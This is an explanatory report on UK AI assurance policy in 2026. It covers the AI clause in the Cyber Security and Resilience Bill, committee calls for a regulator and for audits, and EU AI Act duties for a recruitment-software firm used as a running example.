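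Two of the measures could affect independent auditors. The government said it would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify developers' claims. For example, an auditor might one day be able to check how much computing power a developer used without relying on the developer's own records. More details of the government's support for this work would follow in the coming months, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

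The government also said it would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. It wanted ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI-related risks in essential services, and learn from serious incidents. None of the measures announced that day placed a new duty on companies to hire an auditor.

In a speech on the same day, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared AI to the factories of the Industrial Revolution. He argued that early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed four factory inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports the government's spending on AISI, but it also supports legislation, because the factory inspectors could enforce an Act of Parliament and AISI has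 no equivalent power over AI developers.

### The new clause in the cyber bill

The bill would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover the cyber security of essential services such as energy, water and health. Under those regulations, a regulator can already inspect an operator, appoint someone else to do it, or direct the operator to hire an inspector that the regulator has approved.

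The bill would extend the regime to more companies, including data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Some would also have to tell the customers they thought the incident had harmed. Regulators could designate a company as a "critical supplier" if an essential service depended heavily on it, and could then directly impose security requirements on the company.

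On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Much of the detail would come later, through secondary legislation and consultation with industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, presents the new clause as much more far-reaching. She says the government would have "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. The powers could apply to a developer anywhere in the world. If a British energy company used an American model, for instance, the bill could cover both the model and its developer.

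Smith accepts that the government has a role in reducing AI risks but objects to how it is taking these powers. The government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected Parliament to have only one real chance to examine it. She also fears that developers will delay releasing models in the UK, which depends on foreign models for its cyber defence. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

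Her point about scrutiny is largely fair. MPs had another chance to debate the clause when they considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, but debates at that stage are usually short. If ministers fill in the details through secondary legislation, MPs will normally have to accept or reject it as a whole.

The figures on delays are harder to interpret. The UK had no frontier AI law during that research, so such a law could explain delays only if developers were anticipating one. They may instead have worried about data protection or online safety rules, or released their models in larger markets first. The higher figure for the EU is consistent with Smith's argument that regulation causes delays, but a comparison of two places cannot prove it.

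The clause's reach would also depend on how regulators used it. A developer would not necessarily become a critical supplier just because a power station used its chatbot to draft emails. In an earlier debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister called the bill's scope "tight" because it concentrated on services whose failure could threaten lives. Pennine Rank would be unlikely to meet that test, since a hospital could still treat patients if its recruitment software stopped working.

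Some companies welcomed the planned focus on incidents. Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks warned that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations and incidents it covered (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). She pointed out that companies often discover what their AI agents have done only months later. A 24-hour deadline would have little effect in such cases, because it starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. Auditors could check whether companies monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents.

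As of 5 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. The House of Lords was due to consider the Commons' latest amendments on 7 December, and both Houses must agree on the same text. Even then, some of the duties on companies may not apply for years. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in the summer that the proposed implementation period stretched into 2029.

### What MPs and peers want

Two parliamentary committees have called for much more than the bill would do. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examined how existing law protects people at each stage of an AI system's life. Its 20 recommendations would give AI developers a duty to investigate and deal with risks, instead of leaving this to the organisations that use their systems (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The committee also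 wanted a new oversight body with strong powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

If Pennine's language-model supplier had its own legal duty to look for risks, Pennine would be more likely to get the evidence it needs about the model.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Besides the lack of a legal right for AISI to test models, these include:

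- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of AI incidents
- no power to restrict or halt the use of a dangerous model
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee also found that nobody had defined which risks were acceptable. Without that definition, a law requiring audits might leave developers to set their own thresholds, as Pennine did for age bias. The committee thinks the government, which answers to Parliament for such decisions, should decide which risks society accepts.

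The committee called for a regulator separate from AISI. A good reason to separate them is that AISI's researchers need developers to talk openly about problems, and developers might be more guarded with an organisation that could also penalise them. But a new regulator would have to compete with AISI and the AI companies for the same few experts, or depend on AISI for technical advice.

Other proposals include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. MPs argue that stronger safeguards would help the economy because people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. The MPs cite OECD estimates that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in UK labour productivity, but these estimates cover the benefits of AI in general and do not show how much of the growth depends on regulation. The committee also sees a chance for the UK to export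 AI assurance.

The government normally replies to a Commons committee within two months, so its response is due in January 2027. The government can argue that sector regulators understand how banks and hospitals use AI better than a single AI regulator would. But no sector regulator is responsible for a model that a developer uses only inside its own company, and the committee lists the lack of controls on such models as one of ten gaps.

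### Which department is responsible

The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT in July 2026, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) reported. DSIT had written the 2025 roadmap and set up the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which had started work only a month earlier.

Narayan, who attends cabinet and works in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is now responsible for AI policy. AI assurance has most likely moved to the business department, whose predecessor managed the government's relationship with UKAS. If so, one department could now coordinate accreditation and AI assurance, which DSIT could not do alone. A third department, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, is responsible for the cyber bill.

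### Rules for UK firms that sell abroad

UK companies may also have to follow foreign rules. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) that an AI agent can fall under several UK and EU laws at once, depending on what it does, where it operates and who uses it. If Pennine sold its software to a hospital in Dublin, it would have to comply with the EU AI Act.

Under that Act, recruitment software is generally high-risk. Pennine would have to manage risks, keep technical records, design the product for human oversight and assess whether it met the requirements before selling it. It could make this assessment without an outside auditor. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. For those, the manufacturer normally needs approval from a body that an EU country has designated.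 Approval from a UK body is not enough. BSI certifies medical devices for the EU through a company in the Netherlands.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Pennine has about a year to prepare for an Irish customer, and could reuse much of its work for ISO/IEC 42001, but its certificate would not prove that Pennine Rank complied with the Act, because the Act's requirements apply to the product.

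The European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose AI models or appoint independent experts to do so. A London developer that offers its model in the EU could therefore face a compulsory outside evaluation there before it does in the UK.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits of large frontier developers from 2028. This requirement would not affect Pennine, but it could help Pennine's customers if Pennine's language-model supplier is one of those developers. The hospital trust could ask for whatever the supplier publishes about its audit, even though no British law would have required the audit.
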